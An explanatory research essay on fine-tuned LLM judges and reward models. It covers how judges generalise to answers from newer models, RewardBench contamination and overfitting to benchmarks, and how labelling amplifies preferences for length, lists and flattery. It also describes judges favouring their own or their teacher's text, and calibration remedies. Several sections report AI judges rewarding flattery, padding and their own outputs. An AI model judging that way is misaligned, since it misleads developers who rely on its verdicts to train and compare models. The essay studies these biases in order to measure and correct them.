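A new benchmark usually has new labellers, new questions and answers from new models, and any of these may cause a judge to do badly. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, September 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses questions with known correct answers, so differences between labellers don't affect the comparison. It varies the questions and the models' answers separately.

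### Separating questions from answers

They describe what a pairwise judge reads as a draw from two distributions:

X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions, including their subjects and difficulty. R is the distribution of answers, which depends on the models that write them. R appears twice because the judge reads two answers. If a judge compares letters to landlords, Q changes when users ask for letters about noise complaints instead of deposits, and R changes when a new chatbot writes the letters.

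The questions came from MMLU-Pro and DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four "weak" models got 17 to 26% right and five "strong" ones got 42 to 50%. Singh and colleagues use the weak models to represent older models and the strong ones to represent newer models. The groups only loosely match release order, since the weak Ministral 8B came out a month after the strong Qwen 2.5 7B.

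Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by preferring one model's style. The weak and strong test sets use the same questions and differ only in their answers.

Singh and colleagues trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and with both, once on answers from three weak models and once on answers from three strong ones. GPT-4o wrote the training judgments, and the answer key determined which were correct.

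A judge evaluates each of 2,500 test pairs in both orders and gets credit for a pair only if it is right both times. Under this measure, called consistent accuracy, guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first answer would score zero.

### Five measures

Let A(t, e) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type t and tested on answers of type e to questions that were not in its training data. The table shows the calculation of the measures for Ministral 8B trained with both methods.

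| Measure | Formula | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | 60.86 − 53.26 = +7.60 |
| BackCompatibility | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | 58.82 − 56.72 = +2.10 |
| CompatibilityShift | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04 |
| QuestionGen, weak answers | A(weak, weak) − the same on seen questions | 56.72 − 61.39 = −4.67 |
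| QuestionGen, strong answers | A(strong, strong) − the same on seen questions | 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.44 |

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on weak answers evaluates strong ones instead, and CompatibilityShift is the change when a judge trained on strong answers evaluates weak ones. RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility measure the effect of replacing the judge trained on weak answers with the one trained on strong answers while keeping the test fixed. QuestionGen compares a judge's accuracy on new questions with its accuracy on questions from the training data, for which the models wrote fresh answers.

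The first four measures together use only four accuracies, so any three of the measures determine the fourth: FutureProof + RefreshAdvantage = BackCompatibility − CompatibilityShift. Both sides equal 4.14 here.

### The results on DeepScaleR

| Starting model and training | FutureProof | Refresh-Advantage | Back-Compatibility | Compatibility-Shift | QuestionGen, weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
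| Llama 8B, supervised | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 | −2.1 / −4.2 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −4.5 / −2.8 |
| Llama 8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −4.9 / −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B, supervised | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 | −2.1 / +0.6 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −4.6 / −5.5 |
| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 | −4.7 / −6.4 |
| Mistral 24B, supervised | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −4.7 / −2.4 |
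| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 | −8.0 / −9.4 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −5.5 / −10.2 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, and training on strong answers instead always improved performance on strong answers. With 2,500 pairs per test, chance alone could produce a FutureProof value of almost three points in either direction, so a single value like −0.9 is weak evidence. Nine negative values are stronger evidence, although the results are not independent because the judges share test questions.

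Singh and colleagues' table shows the 7.6-point gain for Ministral 8B with both methods, but they attribute it to Mistral 24B with DPO and conclude that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. The maths results don't support that conclusion, because the two models gained 4.4 and 4.3 points with DPO alone. On MMLU-Pro, the larger judge did gain more with both methods, 4.4 points compared with 3.2 for the smaller one.

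### Harder answers or unfamiliar ones

Strong models may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. The untrained versions of the three judges support this. Without training on either kind of answer for this task, they did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on strong answers than on weak ones, 3.5 on average. Judges trained on weak answers had nearly the same average drop, 3.6 points, so FutureProof alone is not evidence that this training made them narrower.

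CompatibilityShift provides better evidence. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers did worse on weak answers, which they should have found easier if strong answers were just harder.

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose strong answers cost every trained judge d points, and a judge gains f points on answers by the models it trained on. Then

FutureProof = −d − f

CompatibilityShift = d − f

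and so f = −½ (FutureProof + CompatibilityShift). For the Ministral judge in the worked example, f is 2.75 points and d is 0.71. Across all nine pairs of judges, f is always positive, ranging from 1.1 to 4.4 and averaging 2.6. The average d is 1.0, and for three pairs it is slightly negative. On MMLU-Pro, for which Singh and colleagues report two of the three starting models, f is again positive every time but averages only 1.0.

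The real effects may not simply add together, and untrained judges lost more on strong answers than expected from a d of 1.0. The estimate of f is more reliable because it also equals (RefreshAdvantage − BackCompatibility) / 2, and both measures compare two judges on the same answers.

Strong answers also seem to be better training material in general. On average, judges trained on them gained 4.1 points on strong answers and lost only 1.1 on weak ones.

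The test answers came from the same models as the training answers, so a judge could have learned to spot mistakes specific to Llama 3.3 70B. Testing each judge on answers from a strong model left out of its training would show whether the advantage extends to strong answers in general. Until someone does this, the result is better described as a fit to the training generators than to strong models in general.

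A newer experiment suggests that comparisons between judges can hold when a different model writes the flawed answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, on 200 questions, each with one correct and one flawed answer. GPT-4o supplied the flawed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote them. The ranking of the judges barely changed in four of the five conditions listed, with correlations of 0.84 to 1.00. The correlation was only 0.25 for answers that left something out, but that condition had just 50 items and the judges' scores were close together. Stable rankings don't rule out a drop in accuracy across all seven judges.

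### Questions the judge has seen before

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 trained judges did worse on new questions than on questions from their training data. The average loss was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2. The new questions were hardly more difficult, since the scores of the untrained judges, for which every question was new, differed by only 0.3 points between the two sets. On MMLU-Pro, the trained judges lost 1.1 to 4.5 points, and slightly harder questions explain a little under one point of that loss.

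The judges can't have memorised the test pairs, because the answers in them were new, but they may have memorised the solutions to the problems. A judge that learned in training that the angle in a certain problem is 76° can reject a new answer of 90° without following its argument. The largest judge's performance fell the most under all three training methods when it was trained on weak answers, and under two of the three when it was trained on strong answers, as one would expect if larger models memorise more.

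Every judge still scored at least five points higher than its starting model on every test, including the mismatched ones. Testing on familiar questions or familiar models exaggerated this gain (G). Some of the gain may come from judges learning to ignore the order of the answers, which raises consistent accuracy a lot.

The answer keys keep this experiment clean, but they also limit what it can show about annotation overfitting. Two competent labellers can't reasonably disagree about which solution gets the correct angle, and the judges were instructed to ignore style, length and formatting. The 2.6 points therefore measure fit to a set of models, not to any labeller's taste. When judges compare letters to landlords, labellers' taste could add a further loss of unknown size.

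The new questions also differed only mildly from the old ones, since they came from the same collection. The results don't include a judge trained on maths problems and tested on MMLU-Pro questions, where the loss might well be larger.

### Overlap between training data and RewardBench

If a judge scores several points higher on questions it has seen, its developer needs to know whether the training data contains test questions. The best-documented case is *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It was built for reward models, many of which give each answer only a number. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts, and many of its pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

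The usual check looks for word sequences that appear in both datasets, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, ran such a check on popular training sets, looking for matches of about seven words or more (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
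|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

More than a quarter of RewardBench's prompts had a match in Preference 700K, and nearly a quarter had one in the original Skywork set. But prompts can share wording without asking the same question. In a later project, the Skywork team found that about 23% of the training examples flagged by a stricter 13-word check were false positives.

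Most of the matches in the Skywork set came from Magpie Ultra, a subset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated. RewardBench's maintainers suspect that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. If so, a developer who never downloaded RewardBench could still train a judge on its test questions by using data that Llama generated.

After the matching Magpie Ultra pairs were removed, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. If those pairs had inflated the scores, the scores should have fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's.

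*RM-R1* (2025) points to another possible reason. Every rejected answer in Magpie Ultra contained a stray formatting marker from chat data, and no preferred answer did. A judge could pick the preferred answer in every pair by looking for the marker, so the pairs may have taught it little about the questions, and losing some of them would do little harm.

Even without this flaw, the effect of the overlap would probably have been small. If familiarity raises scores by 4.9 points, as in the maths experiment, and 23% of the questions are familiar, the overall benchmark score rises by only about 1.1 points.

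A judge can also fit a benchmark's patterns without having seen any of its questions. In RewardBench's maths items, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a typeset box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, a set of altered RewardBench items, and found that accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A judge that relied only on format would have dropped almost to zero, so content still decided most verdicts, though format evidently decided about a fifth of them.

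### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

By 2025, the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced it with *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six subjects, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%.

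Models score about 20 points lower on the new version, partly because the format changed. If a judge prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer with probability p, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the right answer out of four with probability p³. A judge with 90% accuracy on pairs would then score 73% without having become any worse. The table applies this formula to seven models from 2024 or earlier, using scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

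| Judge | RewardBench | Expected with four answers (p³) | RewardBench 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, reward model | 95.1% | 86.0% | 76.5% | −9.5 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, cleaned data, reward model | 94.3% | 83.9% | 75.3% | −8.6 |
| InternLM2 20B, reward model | 90.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% | −17.1 |
| FsfairX 8B, reward model | 84.7% | 60.8% | 62.9% | +2.1 |
| RM-Mistral 7B, reward model | 80.9% | 52.9% | 59.6% | +6.7 |
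| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7% | 65.2% | 64.9% | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 84.2% | 59.7% | 64.7% | +5.0 |

The expected scores are rough. The three wrong answers to an easy question are probably all easy to reject, which would push the true figure above p³, and the new subjects are not equally hard. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o scores almost exactly as expected, while all 14 earlier reward models that had scored above 90% on RewardBench fall 6 to 17 points short. Results vary more among reward models with lower RewardBench scores: some do better than expected, as in the table, but a small InternLM2 model falls 16 points short.

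Luck on the old test can't explain the shortfall, because with 2,985 items it would account for about a point at most. The shared prompts don't seem responsible either. After these were removed from the training data, the two Skywork models scored slightly higher on RewardBench but 0.5 and 1.3 points lower on RewardBench 2, the opposite of what one would expect if the overlap had inflated only the RewardBench score.

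A more likely cause is that developers chose their data and settings with RewardBench in mind. Malik and colleagues suggest something similar, based on reward models they trained without tuning them to either version of the benchmark. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.97 for 17 of these models, and less strongly for models from other developers. They call this a sign of possible "metric capture". The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because they deliberately picked models that varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation.

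The RewardBench leaderboard also offered fewer independent results than it seemed to. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. A quirk that raised benchmark scores could therefore appear in most of the leading entries. They also found that going from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on seven newer tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models to train a chatbot.

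Fine-tuning can still produce gains that carry over to other benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on 26 million pairs, reached 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and beat every earlier open reward model on all six other benchmarks. Overfitting to one benchmark would not easily explain these results, particularly since the developers had searched the training data for prompts from all seven benchmarks.

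RewardBench 2 is now going through the same cycle. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of its items to develop written instructions for judges and tests the judges on the remaining 1,263. The two sets share no items, but their questions come from the same sources and their labels follow the same rules, so the test measures how well the judges perform on data similar to what was used to develop their instructions.

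*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead limits contamination by accepting only benchmarks published no more than a month before the base model. This helps only if the questions are as new as the benchmark. RewardBench, for example, came out in 2024 but included questions from MT-Bench that had been public since 2023.

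## How labels pass a labeller's tastes to a judge

A labeller's taste has little effect on labels for questions that have an answer key. Most labels used to train judges are for questions without one, and they record which answer the labeller preferred but not why. The judge has to infer the reason from what the preferred answers have in common, which can include features that had no effect on the labeller's choice.

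### How 60% becomes 80%

Suppose a team labels 100 pairs of letters to landlords and prefers the longer letter in 60 of them. In half of the pairs, the judge can detect what makes one letter better, such as a correct deadline. In the other half, it can detect only a difference in length. The team prefers the longer letter in 30 pairs from each half.

In the first half, the judge always picks the better letter, which is the longer one in 30 of 50 pairs. In the second half, always picking the longer letter is right 30 times, while tossing a coin would be right about 25 times, so the judge learns to pick the longer letter in all 50 pairs. Overall, it picks the longer letter in 80 of 100 pairs, although the team picked it in only 60. Its accuracy is 80%, five points higher than if it ignored length, so a test on new letters labelled by the same team would not reveal that the judge favours longer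 letters more than the team does.

The training loss shows where the exaggeration comes from. Many judges give each answer a score, and training lowers −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. If w is the extra score for being longer, the average loss in the second half is

L(w) = −0.6 log σ(w) − 0.4 log σ(−w)

This is lowest when σ(w) = 0.6, so w is about 0.41. That value correctly implies that the longer letter has a 60% chance of being preferred. But an evaluator exaggerates the preference when it turns scores into verdicts, because any positive w makes the longer letter win every time. Labelling more pairs of the same kind would leave w at about 0.41.

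*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens in DPO, whose loss has the same form. A feature may predict the winner directly, as length does here, or it may correlate with real quality, so that the model learns to reward the feature as well. If complete letters tend to be long, a judge can learn to reward length and later pick a letter that is merely padded. Both effects come from the make-up of the data, so collecting more of it doesn't help.

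Ignoring length altogether doesn't solve the problem, because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of reducing a judge's reliance on length also lowered its overall accuracy. Its failures more than doubled on questions where the annotators preferred the longer answer.

Written guidelines don't always keep unwanted features out of the labels either. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explicitly discourages flattering the user. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma labelled answers according to that constitution, but a scoring model fitted to Gemma's labels still gave flattery a positive weight.

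### Altering one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges rely on five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. An ordinary answer with more jargon may also be longer or more accurate, so to isolate each feature they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. The judge compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o rewrote both, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

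Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The model judges included four reward models trained on the cleaned Skywork data, the collection that shared prompts with RewardBench. The researchers also sampled 2,500 training pairs and counted how often, when only one answer had the feature, that answer was preferred.

| Feature | Preferred in the training data | Preferred by the trained models | Preferred by people |
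|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as the models |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | – | 60.1% | 33.7% |

The trained models chose the longer answer about 26 percentage points more often than people did, and the gap was about the same for the answer with more jargon. With ties and split votes removed, the human figures are consistent with people choosing the longer answer in 30 of 89 pairs and the one with more jargon in 19 of 91. Each human figure therefore has a margin of error of eight to ten points, much smaller than the gaps. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for models, but the signs also differ, since people tended slightly to choose the answer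 with less of a feature.

Only the figures for lists follow the pattern of the invented example, rising from a 65.5% share in training to 89.5% in the verdicts. People liked the lists just as much, so this is not a fault. The models chose the jargon version less often than the training labels did, and less than half the time, so they disliked jargon, but much less than people did. One possible reason is that jargon in the training data often came with expertise, whereas in the altered pairs it only made a simple answer harder to read.

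The training labels are only partly human, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, in which GPT-4 wrote deliberately flawed answers to serve as the worse ones. A feature's share in the collection therefore reflects both labellers' preferences and how its builders made the pairs.

The comparison also doesn't include the four models without the Skywork training, so it can't show that the labels created these tastes. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had similar tastes, but they chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the Skywork models chose it less often than people did.

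Better evidence that labels matter is that a thousand of them can change a judge's taste considerably. To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on the result. Training on 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones lowered the models' preference for jargon by 25.8 points (95% interval 12.5 to 39.1). Preference for length fell by 15.2 points and for vagueness by 29.8, while average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

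The correction worked less well where the models had not initially overvalued a feature. For lists and for flattery, the models' disagreement with people rose by about four points, though chance could explain both changes. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, also within chance, even though the models now chose longer answers much less often. Bringing the models' rate of choosing longer answers closer to people's is evidently easier than getting them to choose longer answers in the same cases.

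Training a judge on labels doesn't always make it prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Skywork-Critic was the only fine-tuned judge and the only one without a length bias. It was, however, strongly biased against citations. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than the other, people were 3.5 points less likely to choose it, and Skywork-Critic was 12.8 points less likely.

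### A judge that prefers its teacher

The labels in these cases came from a mixture of people and models. When a single strong model supplies all the labels, the risk is teacher preference bias, which Liu, Li and colleagues tested with GPT-4 as the teacher.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Auto-J's training pairs with GPT-4's labels and written explanations. They then had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs and trained a second copy of Mistral on its judgments, so the two judges differed only in their teacher. The main test was a subset of OffsetBias in which GPT-4 wrote every worse answer, after being told to go off topic, include errors or leave things out. Other models wrote the better answers, so a judge that favours GPT-4's text should do badly.

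The table gives percent accuracy on this test, a RewardBench sample and human votes from Arena. The last two rows show the corrected judges described below.

| Labels used to train Mistral-7B | OffsetBias | RewardBench | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 83.5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 96.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 93.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 91.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 94.7 | 59.8 |
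| GPT-4, corrected with Qwen | 37.3 | 94.5 | 60.8 |

Training on GPT-4's labels lowered the judge's accuracy on OffsetBias by 14 points and raised it on all six standard benchmarks by 5 to 18 points. This is clearer evidence of annotation overfitting than most comparisons of public judges offer, because it includes the model the judge was trained from. However, accuracy fell only on OffsetBias, which was designed to expose such overfitting, and it rose by 12 points on Arena's human votes.

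Mistral chose GPT-4's bad answers in about two thirds of the pairs even before training on any of the labels, so most of this preference didn't come from GPT-4's labels. Training on GPT-4's labels strengthened the preference most. Labels from GPT-3.5, a related model, strengthened it somewhat, and labels from Qwen weakened it slightly. On RewardBench, the judge trained on GPT-4's labels scores highest and the one trained on Qwen's scores lowest, which fits the suspicion that the benchmark's design favours GPT-4's preferences.

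Liu and colleagues did not test flawed answers by another strong model, and they acknowledge that they tried no other teacher. GPT-4's flawed answers were fluent and detailed, so a judge that had learned to prefer polish in general would also have chosen them. Comparing them with the same number of flawed answers by Claude would show how much of the 14 points is specific to GPT-4.

### What the explanations add

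The training data contained GPT-4's explanations as well as its labels. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues kept the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer, so only the explanations differed. They also repeated the experiment on a second dataset, the Preference Collection. The table shows accuracy on OffsetBias.

| Training pairs | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher | Gap in points |
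|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, all | 26.9 | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| Auto-J, same labels | 23.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Preference Collection, all | 31.4 | 25.3 | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection, same labels | 32.0 | 24.7 | 7.3 |

They conclude that labels and explanations both contribute to the bias, because the gap is smaller when the labels match. The gap did shrink on Auto-J's data, but it grew on the Preference Collection. The explanations clearly contribute to the bias on both datasets, while the evidence about labels is mixed. Judges trained only on verdicts might therefore show less bias.

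One of their examples shows what a judge learns from such explanations. A user asks for two topics for a persuasive essay. The first answer gives two topics, one per line. The second proposes themes for a classroom debate, with long lists of pros and cons. The judge trained by GPT-4 picks the second for its vividness and depth of knowledge, and even rates it as following the request more closely.

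Their correction brings in a second model, the assistant, which is supposed not to favour the teacher's answers. It has three stages:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs. Liu and colleagues train an auxiliary model by DPO on 1,000 pairs where teacher and assistant agree, and use it to measure how clearly the preferred answer wins in every pair. They discard pairs with a small margin.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take them into account.
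3. The judge trains on the remaining labels and the new explanations.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering the labels alone gave 27.4%, and rewriting the explanations alone gave 33.5%, which again suggests that the explanations matter more. The corrected judge also did better than the one trained on GPT-4's raw judgments on five of the six standard benchmarks, but scored 1.5 points lower on RewardBench.

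The 39.1% probably overstates how well the method works. The method discards pairs whose margin is below a threshold, and accuracy was only 27.7% with a lower threshold and 23.9% with a higher one. Liu and colleagues mention no separate data for choosing the threshold. GPT-3.5 is also an odd choice for an unbiased assistant, since it comes from GPT-4's family. With Qwen, which doesn't, the method reached 37.3%. But training on Qwen's own judgments gave 36.0%, so the more elaborate procedure gained little on this test. It helped more on others, for example reaching 60.8% instead of 56.5% on Arena's votes. Even the best version chose the bad answer in about three pairs out of five.

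*Codifying the Judge* (2026) relabels 20,000 pairs from the Prometheus and JudgeLM data with 80 small programs in place of GPT-4. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored 3.6 and 4.1 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's labels gave the best RewardBench results of three kinds, but they compared GPT-4 only with other language models. In both studies, changing the labeller while keeping the same pairs changed how the judge performed on a separate benchmark.

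### Where the two failures meet

A judge that has overfitted to GPT-4's judgments may favour student models trained on GPT-4's answers, even if neither the judge nor the students are GPT models. This preference leakage by inheritance arises through annotation overfitting and requires four causal links.

The first is that the labeller prefers its own text. Researchers have tested this often, including on recent models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own 2.22 places higher, but its bias was negative when it scored answers instead of ranking them. The same labeller might therefore pass on a taste for its own answers through rankings but not through scores.

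The second link is that the judge learns this taste from the labeller's judgments. Liu and colleagues tested this link, but only with GPT-4 as the labeller and Mistral-7B as the judge.

The third is that students write like their generator, which researchers have confirmed with classifiers for several generators. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two different models on the same data. As a judge, each model then favoured its own answers over the other's less than it had before training. A likely reason is that the two models' answers had become more alike.

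The last step, that the judge overrates models that learned from the labeller, is still an inference. Li and colleagues tested inheritance only in the other direction, with a generator that had learned from the judge. The closest evidence is in an appendix by Malik and colleagues, who trained reward models on two datasets, Skywork and the Tulu preference mix. The Tulu mix contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and was also used to train Tulu, an open chat model, so GPT-4o's labels shaped both Tulu and the reward models trained on the mix. Those reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than the ones trained on Skywork did.

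As a simpler explanation, Malik and colleagues point out that the mix contained answers written by an earlier version of Tulu, so the reward models had already been trained on Tulu's text. The two datasets differ in their questions, size and labellers, and there was no human measure of the quality of Tulu's answers. Reward models also favoured answers from their own base model, whichever dataset they were trained on, so the labeller is only one source of such a preference.

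The missing experiment would extend the crossed design behind the PLS. Two unrelated models would label the same pairs, and each set of labels would train a separate copy of the same judge. Each model would also write training data for its own student. If the judge trained on the first model's labels gave that model's student a higher win rate than the other judge did, that would show that the labels had passed on a bias towards the labeller's student. This bias may well be smaller than the bias towards the labeller itself, since a student copies its teacher imperfectly.

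### Fitting the labels on purpose

Janusko and colleagues deliberately fitted the shopping judges to the raters, and they present this as calibration. They trained a separate set of vectors for each judge and quality on 9,615 rated replies and tested them on 1,941 others. The shop can train new vectors when its guidelines change.

The vectors learn more than the written instructions contain. When Janusko and colleagues removed the instructions, leaving only the vectors and the reply (plus the customer's profile where needed), Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement with the raters did not fall on any of the three qualities. Llama 3.1 8B depended more on the instructions, and its agreement on toxicity dropped from 0.752 to 0.583. The tuned judges also agreed with the raters more than untuned judges with the full guidelines did.

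That extra agreement could come from a sensible reading of unclear cases or from a habit, such as rarely giving a 1. Janusko and colleagues say their experiments can't separate knowledge of the task from the annotators' behaviour. The distinction may not matter for the shop's purpose, because a judge that reproduces both will predict its raters' scores.

The same fit to particular raters becomes a mistake when the scores are published on a leaderboard as a measure of quality. A model developer comparing general chatbots rarely has a particular group of raters in mind, and may not need a fine-tuned judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* advises training one's own judge only when the task involves substantial private information.

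G, a judge's gain over its starting model on another dataset, is the test for using the judge elsewhere. The shopping judges had a positive G on ToxiGen, but deliberately fitting a judge to labels can also make it worse. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used the same 3,349 human labels to fully fine-tune a judge with 24 billion parameters and to train a 41-parameter probe that reads preferences from inside the unchanged judge. The fine-tuned judge got worse on safety, while the probe avoided this. The researchers had not adjusted the fine-tuning settings, so a more careful run might have avoided the loss too.

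G can't show whether a judge has learned its raters' standard or only something that correlates with it. A shop's raters might prefer complete letters, while its judge might have learned to pick long ones. Both would usually pick the same letter, so agreement on new items labelled by the same raters would be high. An evaluator can distinguish these cases with the one-feature alterations of Bharadwaj and colleagues, provided that the shop's own raters judge the altered pairs. Suppose the evaluator pads a letter with empty sentences. If the raters still prefer it, length is part of their standard and the judge is right to reward it. If they reject it and the judge picks it, the judge has made an error even by the standard it was trained to follow.

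Nobody has yet run this test on the shopping judges. If the labeller is a model such as GPT-4, its agreement with the judge on padded letters would be weaker evidence, because GPT-4 may also favour padding. People would then have to judge the altered pairs.

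## Remedies and how well they work

A good remedy for preference leakage removes a judge's bias toward its student models without changing its other verdicts. Li and colleagues tested five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. They could count a judge's mistakes by checking its verdicts against the human ones, which isn't possible with the PLS because it only compares two judges with each other.

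### Counting mistakes in both directions

The Error Bias measure is the difference between two error rates. One answer in each pair comes from the target, the model that the judge may favour, and people decide which answer won.

Error Bias = (wrong choices of the target ÷ pairs the other model won) − (wrong choices of the other model ÷ pairs the target won)

Suppose people compared 200 pairs of letters to landlords and preferred the target's letter in 100. The judge wrongly picks the target's letter in 30 of the 100 pairs where people preferred the other one, and wrongly rejects it in 12 of the 100 where people preferred it. Error Bias is 30 − 12, or 18 points. A judge that made 20 mistakes in each direction would score zero, as would, on average, one that chose at random.

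| Remedy | Error Bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning in the judge's instructions | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not report the number of pairs or the judge's accuracy under each remedy. With 500 pairs in each group, a score of 18 would have a margin of error of about five points. Comparisons on the same pairs are more precise, but changes of one to three points are still weak evidence. Only contextual calibration clearly stands out. Warning the judge not to favour its own answers probably had little chance of working, because judges could rarely pick out their students' answers when asked.

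It is also unclear what the 17.8 measures. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and the student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 points measure GPT-4's preference for its own text (self-preference), and the earlier reading of this figure as a preference for students is wrong.

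Noise in the human verdicts could explain much of the measured Error Bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs and people misjudge 10% of the pairs. They will credit the student with 26 wins, eight by mistake, and GPT-4 with 74, two by mistake. Measured against these verdicts, a judge that never erred would seem to favour GPT-4 wrongly in 31% of the student's wins and the student wrongly in 3% of GPT-4's, an Error Bias of 28 points. The remedies can still be compared with one another because they were tested on the same pairs, but an Error Bias of zero may not be the right goal.

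### How calibration works

Calibration leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts its output. Li and colleagues describe the method in words, and the simplest formula that fits is

ℓ′ = ℓ − b

where ℓ is the logarithm of the judge's odds that the target's answer is better, and b is an estimate of its bias. Automatic calibration uses one b for everything. Contextual calibration uses a separate b for each kind of evaluation, estimated from similar cases held back for the purpose.

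For example, a judge might have a bias of 0.8 on letters and 0.1 on maths answers, and give the target a 60% chance of winning in one pair of each kind. Contextual calibration lowers this to 40% for letters and 58% for maths answers, so only the verdict on the letters changes. Using a single average b of 0.45 would lower both chances to 49% and change both verdicts.

Automatic calibration made things worse, which is odd because subtracting a positive constant from the target's odds can only reduce wrong choices of the target and increase wrong choices of the other model. Error Bias should therefore fall or stay the same. If the method worked as described, the estimated constant b must have had the wrong sign, perhaps because the held-back cases differed from the test cases.

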